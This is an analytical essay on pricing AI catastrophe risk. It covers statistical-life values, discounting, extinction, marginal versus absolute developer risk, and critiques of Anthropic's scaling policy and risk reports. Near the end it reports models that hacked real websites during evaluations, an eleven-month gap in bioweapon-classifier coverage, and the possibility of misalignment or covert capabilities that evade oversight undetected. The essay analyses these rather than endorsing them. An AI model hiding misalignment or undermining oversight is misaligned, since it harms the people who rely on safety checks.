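Most estimates of the value of a statistical life come from wages. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death and pays $1,000 a year more than an otherwise similar one, 10,000 workers who take it together receive an extra $10 million a year for one expected death. Other studies ask people directly what they would pay to reduce their risk. EPA (2024) lists 26 estimates of both kinds, from $1.3 million to $30 million in 2022 dollars. The agency's standard figure, $10.7 million, is the mean of a distribution fitted to these estimates. All the studies date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA acknowledges that they may reflect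 outdated attitudes to risk and income.

The US Department of Transportation has a more recent figure of $14.2 million, for analyses with a 2025 base year. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) shows the figure rising from $9.1 million in 2012 as prices and real incomes grew. The department used $12.5 million for 2022, so two federal agencies' figures for that year differed by 17%.

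If each death is valued at a round $10 million, one million deaths come to $10 trillion. The department's figure would raise the total to $14.2 trillion, and the lowest and highest values from EPA's 26 studies would give $1.3 trillion and $30 trillion.

The value placed on a death can also depend on the victim's age. IFP valued American COVID-19 deaths at about $500,000 per quality-adjusted life year lost, where one such year is a year in full health. Its totals work out at $3.0–4.6 million per death, because most of the victims were old or ill. At $10 million each, the same deaths would have cost two to three times as much. IFP used life years instead of the value of a statistical life (VSL) because it considers a VSL suited to cases where nobody knows who will die, and by 2022 the victims were known. That reasoning favors the VSL for a future AI catastrophe, which might kill people of any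 age. EPA doesn't recommend valuing deaths by life years, since studies disagree about whether people pay less for safety as they get older.

Adding the value of lives lost to lost output can count some of the damage twice. A person's value of a statistical life (VSL) already includes the value to her of what she would have earned and consumed, so the two figures overlap if the output figure includes the work she would have done. The overlap is small when most victims have retired, but could be large in a disaster that kills many workers.

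### From small risks to large ones

At $10 million per statistical life, a 1-in-100,000 risk costs $100 per person and a 1% risk costs $100,000. Jones points out that the second amount is more than annual GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. A 50% risk would cost $5 million, or three times what an average American consumes in a lifetime. People can't pay that, so the $10 million figure must stop being valid somewhere between the small risk and the large one.

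Martin and Pindyck call the VSL a "local measure", meaning that it holds only near the level of risk where economists measured it. In their notation,

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) u′(w) + p v′(w)]

where p is the person's probability of dying, w is her wealth, and u and v are the well-being she gets from that wealth if she lives or dies. The numerator is what she gains by surviving. The denominator is how much an extra dollar is worth to her on average, given that she may not live to spend it. As p rises, a dollar kept is worth less and the VSL goes up. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect.

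Martin and Pindyck expect an individual or a society to pay much more than the value of a statistical life (VSL) to prevent a certain death. A society may well pay that much to rescue one person, but it can't do so for everyone at once. An individual usually can't pay that much even to save herself, because the average VSL is about seven times lifetime income. Martin and Pindyck note that applying the VSL to a country's whole population can easily give a total of more than 40 years of its GDP. At $10 million per person, the total for the United States is about 118 years of GDP.

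An expected-damage figure can still make sense when D is a sum nobody could pay. If a catastrophe that kills everyone has an annual probability of 0.01%, each person faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying from it each year, and at the EPA's price the expected damages are $1,000 per person per year. EPA regulations typically change individual risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, so it is reasonable to apply the agency's price to a risk of this size. If the annual probability were 1%, the risk would be ten times the largest the agency normally handles, and the calculation would be much harder to defend.

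The kind of risk matters as well as its size. Workers have at least some choice about taking dangerous jobs and usually die one at a time, while an AI catastrophe would kill many people who had never agreed to the risk. EPA lists eight such differences that affect how people see a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable or catastrophic, and warns that applying a VSL from one kind of risk to another may bias the result. But researchers haven't agreed on how large the adjustments should be, or even whether they should raise or lower the figure, so the agency keeps its standard VSL and treats most adjustments as sensitivity tests.

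Some economists measure a large risk by the share of its consumption a society would give up, every year from now on, to remove it, instead of putting a dollar price on it. Martin and Pindyck put this share at more than 10% for major pandemics. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% to avoid extinction by AI, even using the low probabilities that they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Because the share can't exceed 100%, this method doesn't produce damage totals as large as a century's GDP. But shares for different catastrophes don't add up. A society that would give up 60% of its consumption to avoid each of two disasters can't give up 120% to avoid both. Martin and Pindyck showed that judging large threats one at a time can lead to bad policy even when the threats are independent.

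### Poorer countries

People with less money pay less for safety, so studies find a lower value of a statistical life (VSL) in poorer countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* gives average VSLs for four groups of countries. The monetary value of a million deaths differs greatly depending on which group's average is used.

| Country income group | VSL | One million deaths |
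|---|---|---|
| Low | $107,000 | $107 billion |
| Lower-middle | $420,000 | $420 billion |
| Upper-middle | $1.2 million | $1.2 trillion |
| High | $6.4 million | $6.4 trillion |

With these values, a million deaths in a high-income country count as much as 60 million in low-income ones. The values for individual countries range from $45,000 to $18.3 million per death.

The choice of VSL can have an enormous effect on D. For COVID-19, it determines whether deaths or lost output account for most of the estimated damage. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan cite 7–13 million excess deaths worldwide. Valued at $10 million each, these deaths amount to $70–130 trillion, at least five times the lost output. At the lower-middle-income value, they amount to $3–5.5 trillion, less than half the lost output.

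The US federal government uses the same VSL for rich and poor Americans. Sunstein (2023) sets out the dispute over this practice in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*. Supporters say a uniform value respects people's equality and takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich. Opponents say it can make poor people pay more for safety than they want to. This objection is strong for a rule that raises the price of food or water. It is weaker for safeguards on advanced AI, because the developer and its customers would bear most of the cost and people in poor countries would share the protection. A uniform value therefore seems better suited to AI safeguards.

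### Extinction

The VSL measures what people would pay to stay alive. It can still put a price on extinction because people alive now may be willing to pay to avoid the risk, even though nobody would be left afterward to pay or to suffer the loss. The simplest estimate of D is the VSL times the world's population. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the particle-collider scare, multiplies $5 million per life by the 6.8 billion people then alive to get $34 quadrillion.

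Posner's figure for extinction, $600 trillion, was far lower. He reduced the value of a life for very improbable disasters because the amount people will pay to avoid a risk does not seem to be proportional to the risk. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this adjustment because the worth of a life doesn't depend on how likely someone is to lose it, and because cost-benefit analysis should protect decisions from irrational reactions to risk. If D is reduced because p is small, multiplying the two also discounts the event twice for being unlikely. The paper also quotes a value of $129,000 for one additional year of life. At that rate, one year for everyone alive in 2009 would be worth nearly $900 trillion, more than Posner's figure for the loss of all their remaining years.

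### Future generations and discounting

None of these sums includes people who would have been born later. Jones leaves them out of his main calculation, then adds one future generation the size of the present one. This triples the value at stake, because he values each member of that generation at twice the figure for an average American alive today, who is about 40 and has already lived half a lifetime.

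Kent went much further in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, equating the destruction of the Earth with the loss of roughly 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number of people alive. That figure corresponds to ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, over the next billion years.

Analysts usually discount distant losses by dividing a loss t years away by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual discount rate. At 3%, the rate IFP used for health losses, a death in 100 years counts about one nineteenth as much as a death today. A disaster in 500 years would have to kill 2.6 million people to count as much as one death today.

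To see what discounting does to extinction, suppose that N people are alive at any time, that each lives for 100 years, and that each life is worth V. Then N/100 people are born every year, and the present value of all the future lives is

(N / 100) × V / r

The lives of people alive today are worth N × V, so future generations add 1/(100r) times that amount. The totals below use N = ten billion people and V = $10 million per life.

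| Annual discount rate | Future lives relative to present lives | Total D |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | One third | $133 quadrillion |
| 1% | Equal | $200 quadrillion |
| 0.1% | 10 times | $1,100 quadrillion |
| 0%, for a billion years | 10 million times | $1 billion quadrillion |

Lowering the discount rate from 3% to zero multiplies the damages, D, by 7.5 million. At 3%, most of the loss falls on people already alive, so D changes little if the analyst includes later generations, whereas at zero its size depends almost entirely on that choice.

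EPA's guidance would put the effective rate somewhat below 3%. Under the guidance, analysts should discount later reductions in risk at the same rate as other costs and benefits, but they may raise the value of safety as incomes grow. If that value grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3%, the effective rate is about 1%, which corresponds to the second row.

Discounting is controversial when the victims are people not yet born. Economic theory suggests that a person will pay less to reduce a risk in thirty years than one today, which is a good reason to discount her own later benefits but not to treat a person born in 2300 as mattering less than she does. Even someone who counts all lives equally should allow for the chance that humanity will die out from some other cause, because the later lives would then be lost even without an AI catastrophe. Jones notes that other extinction risks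 can enter his model through the discount factor. A constant 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other causes would work like a 0.1% discount rate, so future lives together would count for ten times as much as present ones, rather than ten million times.

Kent also asked who would suffer the loss of future lives, since those people would never exist. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object to basing government policy on those lives. They argue that counting them in full "overshoots", because it would require extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. With Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 100 million lives on average, worth $1 quadrillion, or about ten years of the world's output. Most voters care only somewhat about future generations and would not accept such a policy.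 Shulman and Thornley think that the interests of people alive today already justify much more prevention than governments pay for. They would add projects that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges to help civilization recover, when people today are willing to pay for them.

It seems best for a published estimate to give the present generation's losses separately, so that readers can use that figure alone or add later generations' losses at a discount rate they choose.

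### What counts as a catastrophe

Laws and surveys avoid most of these questions by setting a threshold. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers risks that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. An earlier version of the bill required more than 100 victims, according to another Assembly analysis.

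MIT's Delphi study set its "catastrophic" level far higher, and Shulman and Thornley use the term "global catastrophe" only for events that kill at least five billion people. Anthropic gives no number, but uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilization of global systems.

| Definition | Threshold in people | Threshold in money | Value of the deaths at $10 million each |
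|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | $500 million |
| MIT's Delphi study | Over 1 million killed | Over $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Shulman and Thornley | At least 5 billion killed | None | $50 quadrillion |
| Anthropic | None | None | Not applicable |

The two thresholds in SB 53 differ by only a factor of two, unlike those in the Delphi study. In a June policy framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends a legal definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, but its own risk reports use the broader meaning.

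A threshold tells an analyst only the least that D could be. If an event that causes over $1 billion in damage has a 2% annual probability, the expected damages are at least $20 million a year, but they could be thousands of times higher. The answer depends on how quickly larger events become rarer. One common model for heavy-tailed damages is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that damage exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). The average damage of events above the threshold is then

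threshold × α / (α − 1)

for any α greater than 1. With an α of 1.5, the average is three times the threshold, so the expected damages are $60 million a year. With an α of 1.1 it is eleven times the threshold, and the expected damages are $220 million. If α is 1 or less, the average has no finite value unless the analyst sets a maximum loss.

### Harms without a price

The Delphi study counted the collapse of democratic norms as a possible catastrophe. Economists have no good way to put such a loss, or a lasting loss of human control over AI, into dollars. They estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from choices people make all the time, such as taking a riskier job or buying a smoke detector. People don't make similar choices about small changes in the risk of permanent dictatorship. Researchers could ask people what they would pay to avoid such a risk, but respondents would have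 no experience with that choice. The loss could also last for centuries, so its dollar value would depend heavily on the discount rate.

Economic output isn't a reliable measure of the damage either, because an AI system that took control from humans might run a very productive economy. An analyst who looked only at GDP would then record a benefit.

MIT's experts could include these harms because their severity scale covered ten areas, from physical harm and financial loss to human rights, democratic norms and privacy. Such a scale lets an analyst rank political harms alongside financial ones, but it doesn't give the dollar value of a safeguard against them.

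Leaving a harm out of a dollar total amounts to valuing it at zero. IFP acknowledges that its COVID-19 estimate leaves out exhausted health workers, disruption to children's social development, and lost social trust. It warns that such losses can weaken institutions and make future disasters worse, so the estimate may miss some of the harm from later disasters as well as from the pandemic itself.

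In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines. The agency argued that its earlier estimates suggested more certainty than it had, but it continued to estimate the industry's costs in dollars. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, object that costs are uncertain too, and that leaving out only the benefits biases the analysis toward weaker rules. For a 2024 standard on fine particles, EPA had estimated up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Newsday reported that W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, called the resulting zero value for lives saved "unprecedented".

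For AI, such omissions make pandemics and cyberattacks look more important than a loss of freedom or control, because their damage is easier to price. An analyst can partly correct for this by working backwards. Suppose a pandemic has expected damages of $110 billion a year and a permanent loss of human control has an annual probability of 0.1%. The two have equal expected damages if the loss of control does $110 trillion in damage, about one year of the world's output. Many people could say whether losing control of civilization forever would be worse than losing a year's output, even though few could put an exact price on it.

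## Which part of the risk is charged to one developer

The expected damages of a catastrophe can be calculated from its probability and the damage it would do, but this doesn't determine how much of the total to charge to any one company. Suppose the pandemic risk of $110 billion a year from the earlier example depended on help from AI. Safeguards at every developer would lower that figure. A single company might instead calculate how much the risk would fall if it withdrew only its own model, and the result would be close to zero because attackers could use another company's. It can therefore describe its part in the same catastrophe as enormous or negligible without an arithmetic error.

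### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires the company to assess the absolute risk that remains despite its safeguards. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic also assessed marginal risk, the part that its own systems add.

Neither figure is the total risk the world faces. Anthropic's absolute figure is calculated as if everyone were as careful as Anthropic, so it will be below the true total if Anthropic's safeguards are better than its rivals'.

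A marginal figure also needs a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list four possibilities: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general and easier to estimate than absolute risk, but they worry about using competitors as the baseline. A company might then weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they took competitors' models into account.

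Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that British nuclear regulation sets absolute limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, regardless of the risk at other plants.

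The baseline can also move. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every new model can look only slightly riskier than what came before. For example, if each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10%, no developer reports an increase of more than 10%, but the risk ends up at 2.6 times its original level.

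### The case against pausing alone

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment because of what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. The total risk depends on several developers. If one pauses to improve its safeguards while the others keep weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The one that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models or influence the rest of the industry, so its pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

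Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the new version: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a RAND report that described the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that fixed standards are clear and consistent but could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

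Anthropic's old commitment was less firm than it looked. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were lax. It now starts from more modest safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

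Williams and Freund think the policy change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a costly and therefore credible signal of danger, and might have pushed governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying going ahead would not have the same effect. Williams and Freund still came to see the new version more favorably, because a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to say so in advance. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive requirements or a pause.

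### Five developers who all pass

The main objection to counting marginal risk is that every developer can pass the test while the total remains unacceptable. Suppose five developers have similar models, any one of which would give an attacker enough help to cause the pandemic. The expected damages are $110 billion a year if at least one model is available. If one developer withdrew its model, the other four would still be available and the risk would be the same, so each developer reports a marginal risk of zero. Withdrawing all five models would remove the entire $110 billion.

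With safeguards, the result is less stark. Let q be the probability that one developer's safeguards fail to stop the attacker, and suppose the five failures are independent. The probability that at least one developer's safeguards fail is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

and one developer's marginal contribution is

q × (1 − q)⁴

because its failure makes a difference only when the other four hold. Multiplying both by $110 billion gives the following figures.

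| Chance that one developer's safeguards fail | Total expected damages per year | Marginal figure for each developer | Sum of the five marginal figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 20% | $74 billion | $9.0 billion | $45 billion |
| 50% | $107 billion | $3.4 billion | $17 billion |
| 90% | $110 billion | $10 million | $50 million |
| 100% | $110 billion | Zero | Zero |

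When safeguards rarely fail, the five marginal figures add up to almost the whole total, so the method leaves out little of the risk. The marginal figure peaks when each developer has a 20% chance of failure. If everyone's safeguards get worse than that, each developer has less risk to report. A $5 billion limit on marginal risk would rule out all five developers at a 20% chance of failure and allow all five at 90%.

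The blog post *marginal risk is bs* compares judging a developer only by its marginal risk to excusing a virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic because another lab is just as careless. The post argues that small increases add up across companies, so if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. It also says that a company can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps more often.

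The post first suggested that one developer's marginal risk should be about the total divided by the number of developers, which would still be far too high if the danger is human extinction. A commenter replied with a case where each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and the first one built has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The probability of extinction is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The author accepted the correction in a footnote and added that failures are also likely to be correlated because developers use similar technology. Correlation widens the gap between the total and the marginal figures. If all five developers in the example share a single flaw that has a 20% chance of defeating their safeguards, the total is $22 billion a year and each marginal figure is zero.

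The marginal figure is still the right one for estimating how much the direct risk would change if this company alone withdrew. A government deciding on a rule for the whole industry, or a group of companies negotiating a joint pause, should use the total, since their decision affects all the models at once. Splitting the $110 billion evenly would assign $22 billion to each developer. These shares would add up to the total, but they wouldn't predict the effect of any single company's decision.

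Real developers are not equally careful. Suppose the safeguards of one developer have a 1% chance of failure and those of the other four have a 50% chance each. The careful developer's figures are:

- Absolute risk (all five are as careful as it is): $5.4 billion a year
- Marginal risk: $69 million a year
- The total the world actually faces: $103 billion a year

If this developer relaxed its safeguards to match the others, the total would rise by $3.4 billion a year. OpenAI's framework, as Williams and colleagues describe it, allows the company to adjust its safeguards when a rival lacks comparable ones, if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The extra $3.4 billion a year would pay for a lot of safeguards, even if a 3% increase may not sound meaningful. OpenAI also says it would announce the change and remain more protective than the rival, so it could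 not lower its safeguards to the rival's level.

A company that wants to use this argument has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out, because developers keep some safeguards confidential and have trouble measuring how well even their own work. They add that some harms grow with the number of users, so a second lax developer does increase the harm. Someone might also combine two models with different strengths to do damage that neither could do alone.

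### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic answers the objection partly through disclosure. It commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. It also publishes recommendations that it thinks would keep catastrophic risks reliably low if the whole industry followed them. It does not promise to follow them unilaterally, but it discloses in its Risk Reports whether it meets them.

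Further requirements apply if Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then publish:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it sees in keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

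The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it.

Other commitments depend on what competitors do. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

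| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
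| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These commitments would help if developers are willing to be careful as long as others are too. They don't cover the five-developer example, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to. In the five-developer case, the only firm constraints are the extra disclosures and the extra approval, which apply only if Anthropic itself judges the absolute risk to be high. It rated all its priority risks as "low" or "very low" in both the February and August reports. Williams and Freund add that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, lobby harder for regulation than it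 has.

### Speeding up other developers

Estimates of marginal risk take the danger from competitors as given. Anthropic's policy refers to the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. But a leading developer can make its competitors' systems arrive sooner, and the February report has a section on how Anthropic may be doing this. Other developers might train their models on Claude's outputs (distillation), which Anthropic prohibits and tries to prevent. They might also obtain Anthropic's secrets or infer its methods from its products. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole field, and its purchases of computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

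Anthropic wrote that the overall effect of this acceleration on risk "isn't obvious", and gave three reasons on each side.

| Faster progress may raise risk because | Faster progress may lower risk because |
|---|---|
| Researchers have less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous | Democracies may keep their present lead over authoritarian states |
| Developers have less time to improve safeguards by trial and error | Developers are more likely to build advanced AI with something like today's methods, which tend to avoid the training most likely to produce dangerous goals |
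| The rest of the world has less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it | Advanced AI is more likely to arrive while computing hardware is still limited, which would restrain any later acceleration |

The reasons for higher risk all concern time for preparation, and they apply no matter who is in the lead. The reasons for lower risk depend on forecasts about geopolitics, training methods and hardware. For example, if future training methods turn out to be safer than today's, the second reason on the right becomes a reason to slow down.

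Anthropic called these indirect effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and described them as meaningful caveats to its conclusions about low risk. It left them out of the ratings, which may be unavoidable, but they could easily be larger than the direct risk. In the example with one careful developer, that developer's withdrawal would remove $69 million a year of direct risk. If its presence spreads better safeguards and lowers the other four developers' chance of failure from 50% to 49%, the total falls by about $560 million a year. If its presence makes them hurry and raises the chance to 51%, the total rises by about $530 million a year. A shift of about an eighth of a percentage point in either direction would match the direct effect.

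The argument against pausing alone therefore depends on whether Anthropic raises or lowers the total risk by continuing, which it says it can't estimate well. Continuing lowers the risk if competitors gain more safety by learning from Anthropic than they lose by racing against it; if the race matters more, a pause would lower it. Mowshowitz, discussing the same section in the August report, leans toward thinking the race matters more. He adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

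### How the August report breaks down misalignment risk

A developer that has decided whose risk to count must still estimate how much harm its safeguards won't prevent. In August, Anthropic attempted this for misalignment, defining the risk as the total expected unmitigated catastrophic harm from misaligned computations. According to Mowshowitz, the definition excludes honest mistakes and counts a computation as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model.

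The main calculation covers unintended misalignment that does harm through one of eight listed pathways. Anthropic sorts this misalignment into three kinds. For each kind, it multiplies the probability, the expected harm and the fraction left unmitigated, then adds the three results.

Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behavior on a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect to see signs of it in training or testing. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For both unknown kinds, the sum includes only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the eight pathways.

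The table sets Anthropic's verbal ratings beside invented numbers, since the company gives none of its own.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Fraction unmitigated | Invented example, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low | 100% × $2 billion × 10% = $0.2 billion |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low | 0.1% × $100 trillion × 40% = $40 billion |
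| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low | 1% × $10 trillion × 10% = $10 billion |

In this example, pervasive misalignment accounts for 80% of the total even though its probability is "very low". Its expected harm is the one factor Anthropic doesn't rate separately, presumably because the harm could be almost unlimited. The result therefore depends mostly on the "very low" probability, which Anthropic doesn't quantify.

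The factors also depend on each other. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that harm from pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If this kind of misalignment exists, he argues, Anthropic has already failed to detect it and is therefore unlikely to have prevented the harm. An estimate of the unmitigated fraction must therefore assume that the misalignment has gone unnoticed, and under that assumption the fraction could be much higher than in ordinary conditions.

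Several of the ratings share an assumption as well. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that is, to be able to undermine its oversight without leaving evidence. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is false, and that pervasive misalignment would then have a 1% probability and go entirely unmitigated. The expected harm in that case is $1 trillion a year. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

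0.95 × $40 billion + 0.05 × $1 trillion = $88 billion

or more than twice the original figure for pervasive misalignment.

### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low" for misalignment, but it chose "low". In a later document on its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, it attributes this choice to "our increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. During one of Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended internet access and hacked real websites in three cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that senior people at Anthropic argued for and against raising the rating.

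Raising a rating because of uncertainty is consistent with the method, since expected damages depend on the average rather than the most likely value.

Mowshowitz is inclined to rate the risk higher, at "medium". He also points out that a rating of "very low" was inconsistent with Anthropic's own reasoning. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and that risk is part of the total, which can't be lower than any of its parts.

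His more basic criticism, that the formula is an accounting identity, also applies to the three kinds of misalignment. Every case is either known or unknown, and every unknown case is either pervasive or context-dependent, so the sorting is correct whatever the facts are.

The three kinds of misalignment differ in how measurable they are. Researchers can count instances of known misalignment and test how often safeguards catch them. For the unknown kinds, they can only infer the probability from what testing has failed to find. That inference is weakest for context-dependent misalignment, which testing is by definition likely to miss. The formula's total is no more reliable than the least reliable factor in its largest term.

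### Eleven months without the classifiers

An error that Anthropic disclosed in August suggests that the fraction left unmitigated can be hard to measure, even though a developer can test its own safeguards. The error concerns biological weapons rather than misalignment, but the same factor appears in both calculations.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has run its more capable models with classifiers, automated filters that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often inadequately.

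After finding the error, Anthropic had a Claude model search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the error was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

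That conclusion seems reasonable for those eleven months. But even if the search would have caught every case, finding none among 50,000 people is statistically consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 17,000. A rate that low would be reassuring for most kinds of misuse, but the expected damages from a pandemic depend on very rare people.

The error matters more for what it says about the estimate of the unmitigated fraction. Suppose tests show that the classifiers stop 99% of dangerous requests, and let s be the share of dangerous requests that never reach a classifier. The fraction left unmitigated is then

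U = (1 − s) × 1% + s

The last column below applies U to a risk of $110 billion a year without safeguards.

| Share of dangerous requests that miss the classifiers (s) | Fraction unmitigated (U) | Expected damages per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $1.1 billion |
| 1% | 2% | $2.2 billion |
| 10% | 11% | $12 billion |

Tests of the classifiers measure the 1% but not s. If s is 10%, improving the classifiers to stop 99.9% of the requests they screen would reduce U only from 10.9% to 10.1%. The contractors' share of all traffic wouldn't reveal s either, because dangerous requests may be distributed very differently from ordinary ones.

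When Anthropic published its February report, the error was still in effect and the company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating of the February risk to "low", although it had found no evidence of harm. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". An estimate of U should allow for such issues, though a developer can only guess how many there are.

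Other developers' unmitigated fractions are even harder to estimate. Anthropic said it disclosed the failure partly to prompt those developers to check for the same problem, but according to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. To calculate its marginal risk, a company has to compare its own U with its rivals'. If it underrates their safeguards, it will underestimate the risk it adds.

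## What delay and lower productivity cost

Safeguards use computing power and staff time, and some delay a release. Anyone deciding whether a safeguard is worth having should estimate its cost to the same people counted in the expected damages. The $110 billion a year in the pandemic example is a loss to the whole world, so it usually should not be compared with a developer's lost revenue.

### Private and social cost

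Suppose a developer delays a model by three months, during which it would have sold $5 billion of services that cost $2 billion to run and were worth $8 billion to customers. The private cost of the delay is $3 billion in lost profit. The social cost depends on what the customers do instead. If they have no alternative, society loses $6 billion, which is the value of the services minus the cost of running them. If they spend the same money on a rival's model that costs as much to run and gives them $7.5 billion of value, society loses only $0.5 billion, because the rival earns the $3 billion in profit that the developer loses.

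Lost market share is mostly a transfer from one developer to another, so a calculation made on society's behalf should leave it out, except where it matters who leads, for example because the rival is less careful. Delay can also harm society much more than it harms the developer. If slower research postpones a cure, patients lose far more than the developer would have earned from it.

Developers also have little private incentive to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies racing to deploy a dangerous technology, and finds that the cost of a catastrophe has no effect on their timing if it falls equally on all of them. Suppose going first is worth $100 billion to a company and going second is worth $20 billion. If the company's expected loss from a catastrophe is $50 billion either way, the payoffs fall to $50 billion and −$30 billion, and going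 first is still $80 billion better. A company that thought its own rush to deploy increased the risk would have some reason to slow down, but it would still count only its own share of the damage.

### From lost productivity to lost time

If a rule slows research by a fraction s for a period T, then at the end of the period the research is behind by

delay = s × T

A rule that slows a developer's research by 5% for a year delays it by about 18 days (0.05 × 365), so the developer reaches in mid-January what it would otherwise have reached at New Year.

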